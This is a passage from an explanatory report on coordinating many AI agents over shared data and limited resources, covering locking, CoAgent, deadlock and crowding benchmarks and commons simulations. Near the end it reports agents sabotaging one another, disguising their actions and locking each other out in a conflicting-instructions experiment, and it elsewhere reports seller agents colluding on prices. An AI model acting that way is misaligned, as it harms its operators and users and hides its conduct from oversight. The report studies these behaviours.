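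Pugachev (2025), in *CodeCRDT*, tested this approach with up to five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents writing small web applications in one shared document. One agent wrote an outline with gaps for the others to fill. To claim a gap, an agent wrote its name next to it, waited 50 milliseconds and read the name again. If the name was still its own, the agent started work. Pugachev's proof that no two agents can claim the same gap assumes that all copies of the document already agree when the agent rereads the name. Updates took a median of 50 milliseconds to arrive and sometimes more than 200, so two agents could each see their own name and start work on the same gap.

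Half of the 600 runs used agents working in parallel, and half used the same system working sequentially. The parallel agents were 13.1 percent slower on average, though results ranged from 21.1 percent faster on a tic-tac-toe game to 39.4 percent slower on a tool for visualising algorithms. Pugachev attributes much of the slowdown to the amount of code, since the parallel agents wrote almost three times as much for the visualiser. They were faster per character on five of the six tasks, but extra code doesn't help an operator who wants a working program.

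No merge failed in any run, as the data type guarantees. But the merged code could still declare the same thing twice or pass the wrong kind of value between parts. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimates that 5 to 10 percent had such conflicts, but also reports rates of 20 percent for simple tasks and 80 percent for complex ones. These figures are inconsistent, so the true rate is unclear.

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes the underlying problem as synchronising files but not agents' assumptions about them. It proposes that agents declare, with each action, what they have read, what they will change and what they assume. It treats this as an open problem, partly because agents' plans and their interpretations of what a user wants can also conflict.

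### Notifying agents and undoing misplaced changes

CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, makes use of something that a conventional program lacks. A language model can often judge whether a change matters to its task, and can repair the affected part of its work without starting again. The system works as follows:

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent puts them in a fixed order. The final result should be the same as if they had run one after another in that order.
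2. Every tool that an agent can use declares what it reads and changes. A tool that changes something also comes with a prepared way to undo it, unless no such way exists.
3. When an agent reads something, CoAgent shows it the changes made so far by agents earlier in the order and hides those made by later agents.
4. If an earlier agent then changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent adds a message to the later agent's context. The later agent decides whether the change affects its plan, and repairs what it needs to.
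5. If an earlier agent's change arrives after a later agent has already changed the same thing, CoAgent undoes the later change, applies the earlier one and then applies the later one again.

CoAgent can sometimes complete the last step without undoing anything. If the later agent set a price to 80, CoAgent can skip an earlier agent's price, since the later agent would have overwritten it anyway. If the later agent raised the price by 5, CoAgent must put the changes in order, because the result depends on the price before the increase.

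The fixed order prevents agents from reacting to each other's changes forever. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8. One agent has to set *x* to half of *y*, and another has to set *y* to half of *x*. If each agent is notified of the other's changes, they both save 4, then correct their results to 2, then to 1, and never stop. If only the later agent is notified, the earlier one sets *x* to 4, the later one corrects *y* to 2, and both stop. The result is the same as if they had worked one after another.

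In the canary case, A came before B in the order. When A repaired the service that B had copied, CoAgent notified B and let both agents continue. B reread the version, saw that only one setting of its canary was wrong, and corrected it with a single command. B finished the correction 6.4 seconds after A's repair and kept the rest of its work. The whole run took 32.8 seconds.

*Compensation* means undoing an action that has already taken effect by carrying out a prepared opposite action. The preparation has to come first because the original action may destroy the information needed to reverse it. For example, a tool that deletes a database must save the contents first. Compensation also can't reverse everything that happened between the action and its reversal. If the shop restores a price after an hour, customers who bought kettles during that hour still paid the wrong price.

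CoAgent's guarantee of serializability assumes that each agent can succeed at its task when the agents run one at a time, in any order. It also assumes that all actions go through tools with accurate declarations, and that an agent correctly judges which parts of its work a notification affects. Lyu and colleagues had to assume correct judgement to prove the guarantee, so they measured how often agents judged wrongly.

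### How the methods compared

Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from a benchmark of office work and five from a benchmark of cluster repairs. For each, they wrote a second task designed to clash with it, and had two agents do the pair at the same time. They ran every pair ten times with each method, and counted a run as correct if its result matched that of doing the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

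| Method | Time in the canary case | Canary correct? | Average speed over ten workloads (one after another = 1) | Interruptions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 50.2 s | Yes | 1 | None |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | No | About 1.5 | None |
| Locking | 53.1 s | Yes | 1.04 | 0.81 deadlocks |
| Optimistic control with retry | 63.7 s | Yes | 0.93 | 0.95 restarts |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Yes | 1.4 | None |

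Without coordination, only 13 percent of runs were correct. CoAgent's correctness was within 5 percent of that achieved by running the tasks one after another. In five of its 100 runs, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. CoAgent used 1.15 times as many tokens as running the tasks one after another, while optimistic control used 1.83 times as many because agents had to repeat so much work.

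The 13 percent figure is weak evidence of how often uncoordinated agents fail in practice, because Lyu and colleagues designed the pairs to clash. This also puts optimistic control at a disadvantage, because when conflicts are rare, agents using it seldom have to repeat work and get most of the benefit of working in parallel. The tests used one inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and only two agents at a time. A stronger model might misjudge fewer notifications, but with more agents, those late in the order would also receive more of them.

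The simplest alternative to CoAgent is to run the tasks one after another. This took about 1.4 times as long as CoAgent but needed no locks, declared tools or prepared reversals, so it is probably the better choice if the work can wait. Locking was on average only 1.04 times as fast as running the tasks one after another, and it was slower in the canary case.

### Are communication failures really timing failures?

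Yang and colleagues argue that many failures that researchers attribute to poor communication or coordination are really problems of *concurrency*, which arise when agents read and change shared data at overlapping times. In one of their examples, an agent sends a plan to its team and a second agent sends a correction, but a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. All the messages were clear, but the team needed a rule about when it was safe to start.

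The example is convincing, but the statistics that Yang and colleagues cite are less so. Their largest figure is that missing synchronisation and conflicting states account for 67.1 percent of failures in an experiment reported in *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The two papers share three authors. Each agent in the experiment received part of the input to a calculation, such as sorting a list, and had to work out the full answer by exchanging information with the others.

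The 67.1 percent is the sum of two categories. In 37.2 percent of the runs that Liu and colleagues classified, agents submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. In 29.9 percent, agents submitted different answers. But these are shares of all classified runs, including the 50.8 percent that succeeded, and 67 runs are in both categories. Counting those 67 runs only once gives about 45 percent of runs with at least one of the two problems. Among failed runs alone, the share could be higher than 67.1 percent, so correcting the calculation doesn't necessarily weaken the argument.

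These may not have been concurrency failures, because the agents' parts of the input never changed and the agents worked in rounds, with messages from one round becoming visible at the start of the next. In one run, an agent submitted its answer without enough information, after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. A rule that made agents wait for all the information could have prevented this, and Liu and colleagues recommend formal checkpoints. But they mainly blame poor reasoning, because agents often had the information they needed and still failed to combine it correctly.

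Yang and colleagues also cite a 100 percent loss of performance at "high contention" in the same experiment. This figure comes from comparing teams of at least 50 agents with a single agent that received the whole input. The agents weren't competing for anything, so the figure measures the performance lost by splitting up the information.

Yang and colleagues take another figure from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), which sorts failures into 14 types. They attribute the 36.9 percent of failures it classes as misalignment between agents to stale reads and inconsistent data. This is their own interpretation, as the original classification has no category for concurrency. Many of the failures come from ChatDev and MetaGPT, which, according to Pugachev, run their agents in sequence. An agent in such a system can still rely on outdated data it read several turns ago, but two agents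 cannot overwrite each other's work by saving at the same time.

Their remaining evidence is mixed. Coding agents did better in separate worktrees, which supports the argument, subject to the earlier reservations about statistical strength. In the CodeR system, removing the plan that put dependent tasks in order reduced the share of software problems solved from 22 to 10 percent. This also fits the argument, although the plan may have helped the agents in other ways too. In another system, MegaAgent, running groups of agents in parallel cut the time from 4,505 to 800 seconds, which shows the value of parallel work but doesn't show the value of preventing conflicts.

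Yang and colleagues limit their claim to agents that read or change shared data while they think. They accept that reasoning or planning may matter more where agents have separate inputs. They also discuss the overhead of the different methods but don't measure it. The limited claim is plausible, but nobody has yet shown what share of failures it covers. An operator can test it on a particular system by running the same tasks one after another. Locks and version checks won't fix any failures that continue.

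### Changes that bypass the software or cannot be undone

All these methods depend on software that monitors what the agents do, and this software often misses some of their activity. Lyu and colleagues report that S-Bus, which uses agents' web traffic to reconstruct what they have read, could not detect 74 percent of reads in a test on programming tasks. An agent that acts on one of those undetected reads can pass every version check and still be working from old information.

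CoAgent avoids this by making agents use only its declared tools. They give up the ordinary command line, which most agents rely on because it can do almost anything. Instead, a separate agent builds new tools when the others need them. This agent may read the system but not change it. In a test on 71 cluster-maintenance tasks, it built 25 tools. Of these, 12 made changes to the system, and all 12 had a working way to undo those changes. Agents with these tools solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for agents with a command line. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the guidance that a list of useful tools provides. The test shows that the restriction need not make agents less capable, at least on one kind of system.

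No such arrangement can control changes made by people or agents who don't use it. If the purchasing manager still orders pans by phone, CoAgent can't notify the stock agent because it has no record of the order. A customer's own agent creates the same problem unless the shop's software puts everyone's changes through the same check.

Lyu and colleagues give external emails and payments as examples of actions that cannot be undone. CoAgent holds back such an action until every agent earlier in the order has finished. Suppose the support agent wants to promise a customer delivery on Friday while the stock agent, which comes earlier, is still arranging the supplier's shipment. The email has to wait, even if the stock agent takes an hour, but the support agent can then base its promise on what the stock agent arranged. If the supplier later cancels the shipment, the shop can send a correction,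 but the customer may already have taken Friday off work.

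## Dividing a limited resource among many agents

Locks and version checks keep shared data correct, but they don't add capacity. The kitchenware shop's software still accepts only so many requests per minute, and a company has only so many machines. Agents can waste this capacity in three main ways. They can deadlock, each holding part of what it needs while waiting for the rest. They can flood a service with requests, most of which it has to refuse. They can also make correlated choices, crowding one server while another is idle.

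### Deadlock

The standard illustration is the dining philosophers problem, which goes back to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table, with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same time, no one can eat, because each is waiting for a fork that a neighbour is holding.

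The same thing can happen to two agents that test software. Suppose each needs the test database and the company's only machine with a graphics card. One agent reserves the database, the other reserves the machine, and neither can start. A deadlock like this requires four conditions at once:

- only one agent at a time can use each item;
- agents keep what they have while they wait for more;
- nobody can take an item away from the agent that holds it;
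- the waiting forms a circle, with each agent waiting for something that the next one holds.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the deadlock. A second database would remove the first. Requiring agents to reserve everything at once, or give up what they have, removes the second. Reservations that expire remove the third. Reserving resources in a fixed order removes the fourth. If both agents have to reserve the database before the machine, the one that fails to get the database won't be holding the machine, so the other can finish. A fixed order adds little overhead, but an agent has to know in advance what it will need. If it reserves the machine and later discovers that it needs the database, it has to release the machine and start again.

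*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language-model agents on the dining philosophers problem. At each step, an agent could pick up its left or right fork, put down what it held, or wait. All five agents ran on the same model, chose at the same time and could not send messages. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25 percent of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55 percent, Grok 4.1 in 70 percent, Llama 4 Maverick in 76.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90 percent. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in only 13.3 percent, probably because all five rarely made the same choice at once.

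These figures come from 20 runs each for GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok, and 30 each for the others. With so few runs, GPT-5.2's true deadlock rate could be from 11 to 47 percent, so it may be no worse than random play. The benchmark also counts a deadlock as soon as the agents hold every fork and none has two, even though they could still put a fork down, so the rates may overstate how often agents would remain stuck.

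Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had deadlocked most often:

| Change for five Gemini 2.5 Flash agents | Runs | Deadlocked | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5% | 0.53 |
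| Memory of the last three steps | 20 | 85% | 0.15 |
| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 20 | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait sometimes before grabbing | 20 | 0% | 0.28 |
| Fixed picking order | 20 | 0% | 0.73 |

One round of messages lets agents announce their plans but not revise them, so if they all announce the same plan, they still collide. Hasan and BusiReddyGari think three rounds gave the agents enough time to settle on different actions, although the agents did what they had announced only 76 percent of the time. The extra rounds required four to five times as many calls to the model.

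The fixed order needed only one more paragraph of instructions. Even-numbered agents reached for the right fork first and odd-numbered agents for the left. Agents 0 and 1 therefore both reached first for the fork between them. One got it and the other held nothing, so the agents could not all be stuck holding one fork and waiting for another. The fixed order produced the most meals but also the least equal shares, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 1 means that everyone eats equally often. The shares were probably unequal because the benchmark always gives a contested fork to the agent with the lower number. An operator could avoid favoring the same agents by rotating the numbers.

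GPT-5.2 did much better than Gemini under identical rules, so Hasan and BusiReddyGari overstate their case when they conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines the outcome. They also tested the picking order and the longer discussions on only one model, and zero deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16 percent. But a fixed picking order logically rules out deadlock if the agents follow it, so an operator doesn't need much statistical evidence to adopt one.

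Larger groups deadlocked less. With ten agents instead of five, Gemini's rate fell from 90 to 10 percent and Llama's from 76.7 to 16.7 percent, with 30 runs for each. A deadlock happens only when every agent is stuck, so one agent that gets two forks prevents it, and ten agents have more chances than five to get out of step. This is probably only part of the explanation, because if the two halves of a ten-agent table got stuck independently, each 90 percent of the time, the whole table would still be stuck 81 percent of the time. The agents' instructions also told them how many philosophers there were, which may have changed their behaviour. The larger table had ten forks instead of five, so adding five agents to a company's existing machines would not have the same effect.

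An operator can recognise a deadlock by tracing which agent is waiting for which. If the chain forms a loop, the agents won't recover unless one gives something up. Without tracing this, an operator can easily confuse a deadlock with excessive caution, and a fixed order won't help agents that wait for no reason. When the philosophers took turns, four of the six kinds of agent never deadlocked, but Claude Opus 4.5 did in 60 percent of runs. Its agents chose to wait in 36 percent of their actions, and most of those runs simply reached the time limit.

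### Flooding

In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the run with 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs averaged about 20,500 requests per accepted job. Anthropic does not report how many jobs the queue could have accepted, so it is unclear how much useful work the excess requests prevented. But handling millions of refusals uses computing power and slows down everyone else.

Suppose 80 agents are waiting for places on a busy machine, and each asks 30 times a second whether one is free. Together they send 2,400 requests a second. If each agent asked once a minute instead, they would send about 1.3 a second, but an agent might learn of a free place up to a minute late.

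Each agent still has a reason to ask more often. If a free place goes to whichever agent asks next, an agent's chance of getting it is roughly its share of all requests. When 79 agents ask once a minute and one asks 30 times a second, that one agent sends 96 percent of the requests and gets nearly every place. If every agent does the same, each has a 1 in 80 chance again, but the service receives 1,800 times as many requests as it would if they all asked once a minute. An operator can tell its own agents to ask less often, but a service used by agents from many operators has to enforce limits itself.

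A *quota* caps how much each party may ask for or use in a given period. With a quota of one request a minute, an agent gains nothing by asking more often. The service should set quotas per principal or operator, since a quota per agent rewards whoever starts the most agents. But fixed quotas can leave capacity idle. If 80 agents each have one eightieth of a machine and half of them have no work, half the machine is unused unless the others can borrow it.

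A *queue* removes the reason to ask repeatedly, because an agent's turn depends on when it joined. The agent submits its job once, and the service notifies it when its turn comes. The queue still needs a limit on jobs per principal, or an agent can submit the same job a hundred times. It also needs a way to withdraw jobs, because an agent may finish the work elsewhere while it waits.

*Reservations* let an agent hold a place while it prepares, but an agent that crashes may never release its place. Putting a time limit on reservations solves this. Suppose a job takes 10 minutes and 5 percent of agents crash immediately after reserving. With a two-hour limit, each reservation occupies the machine for an average of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 120 = 15.5 minutes, and 61 percent of that time is useful work. With a 15-minute limit, the average is 10.25 minutes and the useful share is 93 percent. An even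 shorter limit could cut off agents that are slow but still working, so agents can renew their reservations while they work. The service should also check that a reservation is still valid before accepting an action based on it.

*Prices* help when some jobs matter more than others. If the shop pays extra for requests during busy hours, the pricing agent has a reason to check competitors' prices at night, while the support agent can still pay to handle an urgent complaint. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) applies this idea to crowded venues, modelling the venue as a participant that manages demand instead of as a fixed number of seats. A price affects an agent only if its instructions or budget make it take cost into account, and pricing favours rich principals over urgent needs.

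Agents may also manipulate prices. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market as competing sellers with identical costs and gave them a private channel. By the third round, they had agreed on minimum prices. When they could not send messages, they still matched each other's prices using the public listings. An operator that lets agents bid for capacity should check whether they similarly agree to keep their bids down.

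*Back-off* means waiting longer after each refused request before trying again. An agent might wait 1 second after the first refusal, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to some maximum. If every request is refused, this agent sends six in the first minute, while an agent that asks 30 times a second sends 1,800. Back-off also adjusts to demand without anyone knowing how many agents there are, because a busier service refuses more requests, so agents wait longer.

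The delay before a retry needs a random part. Suppose a service fails and refuses all 80 agents at the same moment. If they all wait exactly 60 seconds, they retry together, and if they are refused again, they will retry together again. If each waits a random time between 0 and 60 seconds, an average of 1.3 requests arrive per second, and more than five arrive in only about one second in 400. Ordinary software should generate the random number, because copies of a model that try to pick a number "at random" may well pick the same one.

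When agents flood a service, refusals rise while the number of completed jobs stays the same. Regular bursts with little traffic between them suggest that agents are retrying at the same time. The service should tell a refused agent how long to wait, and the operator should make sure that the agent's software waits that long. This problem is harder for public websites, whose owners may not know that the visitors are agents.

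### Correlated choices

Agents can waste capacity even if each sends only one request. The El Farol problem, which the economist Brian Arthur published in 1994, is named after a bar in Santa Fe. In it, 100 people decide separately each week whether to go to the bar, and the evening is pleasant only if at most 60 come. Any forecast that they all share and act on will be wrong, because the bar is crowded if everyone expects a quiet evening and empty if everyone expects a crowd.

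People can still do reasonably well if they decide independently. If each goes with probability 0.6, about 60 come on average, and the random differences largely cancel out. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for how much attendance varies when the choices are not independent. Let *N* be the number of agents, *p* the probability that each one goes, and *c* the correlation between any two agents' choices, which is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always choose the same. The variance of attendance is

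N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) c].

Each agent contributes p(1 − p) on its own, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds c times as much. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far attendance typically strays from its average. With *p* = 0.6, the results are:

| Agents | Correlation | Average attendance | Standard deviation | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
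| 100 | 0 | 60 | 4.9 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 60 | 22 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 600 | 15 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 600 | 220 | 37% |

Variation in agents' choices doesn't average out as the group grows if the choices are correlated, as it would if they were independent, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. An operator that wants room for demand two standard deviations above the average needs about 631 places for 1,000 independent agents. At a correlation of 0.2, it would need 1,039 places, more than one per agent.

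Anthropic's experiments suggest that copies of a model often make similar choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch the same name, so two agents picked at random had at least a 35 percent chance of matching. In another, agents wrote short stories on any subject they liked, and several of them, across several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When agents in a swarm were each told to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which computes realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. They chose similar projects even though they could have talked to each other first, and they ran into similar failures. None of these tasks involved a limited resource, so they don't show how much capacity similar choices would waste.

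Mori and Johnson tested language-model agents on the El Farol problem. In each of 43 runs, a group of three or four agents played 30 to 100 rounds. Each round, every agent decided whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. The agents knew the group's size and the resource's capacity, and saw how many agents had requested it in recent rounds, but could not communicate. An agent gained a point for requesting a unit when there was enough capacity or for not requesting one when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. The instructions also gave many agents a personality, such as optimistic or risk-averse.

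When four agents shared a resource with room for two, groups of larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded it in 72.5 percent of rounds. Groups of smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, did so in 53.8 percent. If each agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to use the resource, the figure would have been 31.25 percent. Mori and Johnson note that personalities and other settings also differed between the runs, so the gap between larger and smaller models may have other causes. They also report no significance tests for this gap. The comparison with coin tosses is more convincing, but the groups were tiny and most of the models are old.

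Mori and Johnson's explanation, that agents that reason alike act alike, does not fit all of their results. When three optimistic agents shared a resource with room for one, they overloaded it in 89 percent of rounds, but the paper's measure of diversity implies correlations of only about 0.06 between them. Three independent agents that each requested the resource in 80 percent of rounds would overload it about as often. The main problem was that the optimistic agents made too many requests, which more independent choices would not have fixed. Groups of risk-averse agents overloaded the resource in only 25 percent of rounds, but agents that rarely made requests could go for dozens of rounds without getting anything. An operator therefore needs to measure how much of the capacity agents use and who gets it, as well as how often they exceed it.

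Letting agents talk may help, but it does not guarantee a solution. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) describes a version in which agents communicate. According to Mori and Johnson, its 20 agents formed social groups, and attendance settled slightly above the bar's capacity.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found clearer crowding in newer models. Each of 16 agents had one job and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. In one test, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received, completed and rejected in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents chose A first, the ten that A rejected moved to B, and the eight still waiting returned to A. This left two jobs for a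 fourth round, although the servers could have finished all 16 in two rounds. When the agents could not see the counts, they finished sooner, because rejected agents mostly tried A again instead of all switching to B.

Hiding information does not always help, though. In another test, server A broke down and recovered, but a delayed status report still listed it as unavailable. The request counts were then the only shared evidence that A worked again. Agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 20 percent of their deadlines when they saw the counts and 74 percent when they didn't.

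Even correct information about the recovery caused crowding. In a further test by Ezaki and colleagues, nine agents were left for the final round, when server A could take six jobs and server B two. The agents saw a record of one successful request to A. In all 24 runs in which Haiku agents also knew that a recovered server stays available, all nine chose A, so six finished and B was idle. An agent that switched to B alone would have been certain to finish, compared with a 6 in 9 chance at A. But if all nine had switched, only two would have finished. All five models tested left some capacity unused after seeing the record.

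### Randomising, mixing models or assigning places

If each of the nine agents had chosen A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4, in proportion to the servers' capacities, they would have finished 7.4 jobs on average. If someone had assigned six agents to A and two to B, those agents would have finished all eight jobs that were possible. Randomising therefore recovers most of the loss without the agents exchanging messages, but it can't guarantee the best result.

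Ezaki and colleagues saw the benefit of agents making different choices in an earlier round of the same game. Twelve agents were left, and there was room for eight jobs. After learning that A might have recovered, 99 percent of Haiku agents tried it, and as a group they finished 6.1 jobs on average. Only 58 percent of Luna agents tried it, and their group finished 7.5.

Raising a model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words, is one way to randomise an agent's behaviour, but it may leave the agent's decision unchanged. Mori and Johnson found that reversing an agent's final decision with a fixed probability kept its behaviour more random than a higher temperature did. They recommend letting the model set the general policy while ordinary software makes each choice at random.

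Randomising works less well when agents have to divide many separate items. In *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), two agents had to collect eight items in at most ten steps without communicating. If both chose the same item, neither got it. When both agents choose items using the same probabilities, the chance that they pick different items is at most 7/8 with eight items left, 5/6 with six, 3/4 with four and 1/2 with two. The chance of collecting everything without a collision is therefore at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27 percent, whatever probabilities the operator chooses.

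Mixing models is another way to make agents differ. In Yuan and colleagues' test, two plain agents running on the same Qwen model collected everything in 41 percent of runs. Replacing one agent's model with Gemma raised this to 53 percent, and using a smaller Qwen model instead raised it to 51 percent. The gain is modest, and different models can still tend to choose the same option.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that mixing different models helps when there is enough capacity for more than about half of the agents, and makes overload worse when there is less. The experiment used seven agents built on very small, old models such as GPT-2, and the models only predicted how many agents would make requests next. Johnson describes the comparison group as identical language models, but its agents actually make independent coin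 tosses whose probability matches the capacity. The result therefore shows that well-chosen coin tosses do better than these mixed models when capacity is scarce, but not that identical language models would.

The most successful method in Yuan and colleagues' test gave each agent a label, "leader" or "follower", and instructions to work out from the shared situation which items belonged to which label. The pair then collected everything in 99 percent of runs, compared with 13 percent when they had the instructions but no labels, and 41 percent when they had the labels but no instructions. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, but the logic is general: identical agents need something that distinguishes them and a rule for using it.

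Some models may not need an explicit rule. Ezaki and colleagues gave agents numbers without saying what the numbers were for. Agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread out more and finished more jobs when the numbers within a group differed than when they were all the same. An operator should still give a rule, since relying on a model to invent one is an unnecessary risk.

Central allocation coordinates agents most fully, because a scheduler can tell each agent exactly which place to use. But it requires information about the number of agents, their needs and the free capacity, and every agent stops if the scheduler fails. Agents may also exaggerate their needs if that gets them more. These problems are usually manageable when one party, such as a server, receives all the requests, and that party should then assign the places. Randomising is better for agents that cannot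 reach a common scheduler. To choose the right probability, they still need rough estimates of the capacity and the number of competitors. Without these estimates, they can retry after random delays that grow with each refusal.

All of these measures are meant to make agents choose differently, which is harmful when they need to make the same choice. Yuan and colleagues also tested items that agents could collect only by choosing the same one. Plain agents succeeded in 97 percent of runs when they saw the items in the same order, but in none when they saw them in opposite orders, even though opposite orders raised their success at dividing items from 41 to 95 percent. Two agents that have to meet on one server, or two reviewers that have to inspect the same change, need a common rule for choosing the server or the change.

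### Resources that agents can deplete

What agents take from a shared budget or fish stock now reduces what is left later, whereas an overloaded server may have its full capacity again within a minute. GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether agents can share a resource that can be depleted. In its fishery, as described in *Social Priors* (2026), five agents start with 100 tons of fish and decide privately each month how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The simulation lasts 12 months.

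If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so the group can continue indefinitely and catches 600 tons in the year. If each agent tries to catch 12, the stock falls to 40 tons and recovers to only 80. The next catch leaves 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents take the rest. Trying to catch just 2 more tons each per month reduces their total catch for the year from 600 tons to 160.

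According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in the original study kept the resource from running out, mostly because the others failed to reason about long-term consequences. The agents could discuss their plans between catches, so a lack of communication was not the main problem.

The problem persists in newer models. Yuan and colleagues ran GovSim with Qwen3.5-35B agents that could not communicate. In the fishery, plain agents lasted 47 percent of the year on average and caught 226 tons. Agents instructed to recognise a contested resource and divide it by label lasted 99 percent of the year and caught 550 tons. Across the fishery and two similar scenarios, average survival was 27 percent for plain agents and 85 percent for agents with these instructions.

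Telling agents to predict each other helped much less, raising the average to only 32 percent. An agent that expects the others to take fish has a reason to take them first. Agents also sometimes divided the wrong amount. When Yuan and colleagues removed the instructions that made agents check whether the resource was contested, survival fell from 85 to 58 percent, because the agents divided the whole stock instead of the part that could grow back. In the fishery, that would mean 20 tons each instead of 10.

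*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested other recent models on a variant of GovSim. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted an average of 10.8 rounds, GPT-5.4 Mini lasted 10.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 lasted 7.8 and Qwen 3.5 Flash lasted 2.8. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from the original fishery, and none of these models is among the strongest current ones, so it's unclear how well the best models would do.

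Agents that reason more are not necessarily more willing to protect a shared resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* also summarises SanctSim, a 2025 study in which agents could pay to punish others for not contributing to a common fund. Reasoning models more often avoided paying to punish and relied on others' contributions, which lowered everyone's returns.

An operator can notice the problem before the resource collapses. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists GovSim's measures as survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and over-usage. Over-usage gives the earliest warning because it shows up in the first month that agents take more than can grow back. An operator that controls access can also prevent over-usage directly. In the fishery, software that refuses any catch above 10 tons per agent would keep the stock at its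 maximum, regardless of the agents' views of each other. But the limit has to change with the stock. If disease halves the fish to 50 tons, the same 10-ton catches would wipe them out in one month.

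## Handling agents that have been given incompatible instructions

Suppose one person tells an agent to rewrite a company's program in the programming language Rust, and another person tells a second agent to rewrite it in Go. Whichever agent finishes last replaces the other's version, so one of the two people doesn't get what they asked for.

Giving each agent its own copy of the code would let both finish. That solves the problem if one of the two people only wanted to see what a Go version would look like, so it is worth asking what each person wants before treating the instructions as incompatible. If both want customers to use their version, someone has to choose between them.

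Incompatible instructions can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose the owner of the kitchenware shop tells the pricing agent to match the cheapest competitor, and the purchasing manager tells the stock agent to take kettles off sale whenever their price is below 90. While competitors charge 95, both agents can follow their instructions. When a competitor cuts its price to 85, the pricing agent matches it and the stock agent takes the kettle off sale.

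### Three agents and one program

The three-language dispute mentioned earlier comes from an Anthropic experiment on how agents handle such a conflict. Each run used three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had administrator rights on a fourth machine, which ran a backend (the part of an application that runs on a server) written in Python. One copy had to move the backend to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript, and nobody told them about each other. Anthropic did 120 runs per model and observed each run for four hours.

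All the models quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other and protect their own work by stopping other agents' programs, cutting off their access and disguising their own actions. Their methods became more aggressive as the conflict went on.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four outcomes. A run ended by *force* if one agent shut the others out, and by *passivity* if all but one refused to continue. It ended in a *truce* if all three agreed to a resolution, either by standing down or in some other way. The remaining runs were *unsettled*. Anthropic's text gives an exact share for only one model:

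| Model | How the runs ended | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all | Dozens of runs still unsettled after four hours |
| Opus 4.8 | No share given | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | No share given; some truces came after a lockout | Mostly within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | 98% in a truce, some of them after a lockout | Mostly within two hours |

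In many of the runs that ended well, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They apologised in notes attached to their code changes, removed their harmful programs, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly.

The experiment shows what can happen once such a conflict has begun, but not how often conflicts begin. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that the researchers deliberately created the conflicting tasks and gave the agents administrator rights. Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment, but its report doesn't describe that behaviour.

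### Mistaking interference for hostility

The escalation begins when an agent wrongly guesses why its work was replaced. An agent installs its version of the program, and a few minutes later a different version is running. The installation may have failed, a colleague may have other instructions, or someone may be sabotaging the work. A colleague's replacement would look the same as a saboteur's, so the replacement alone is not evidence of sabotage. Wikipedia's bots also revert each other's edits without hostility.

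An agent that wrongly assumes another is hostile can then provoke real hostility. If the Rust agent shuts out the Go agent to protect its work, the Go agent now has good evidence of an attack and may retaliate, which seems to confirm the Rust agent's original belief. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their repeated failure to consider the other agents' goals.

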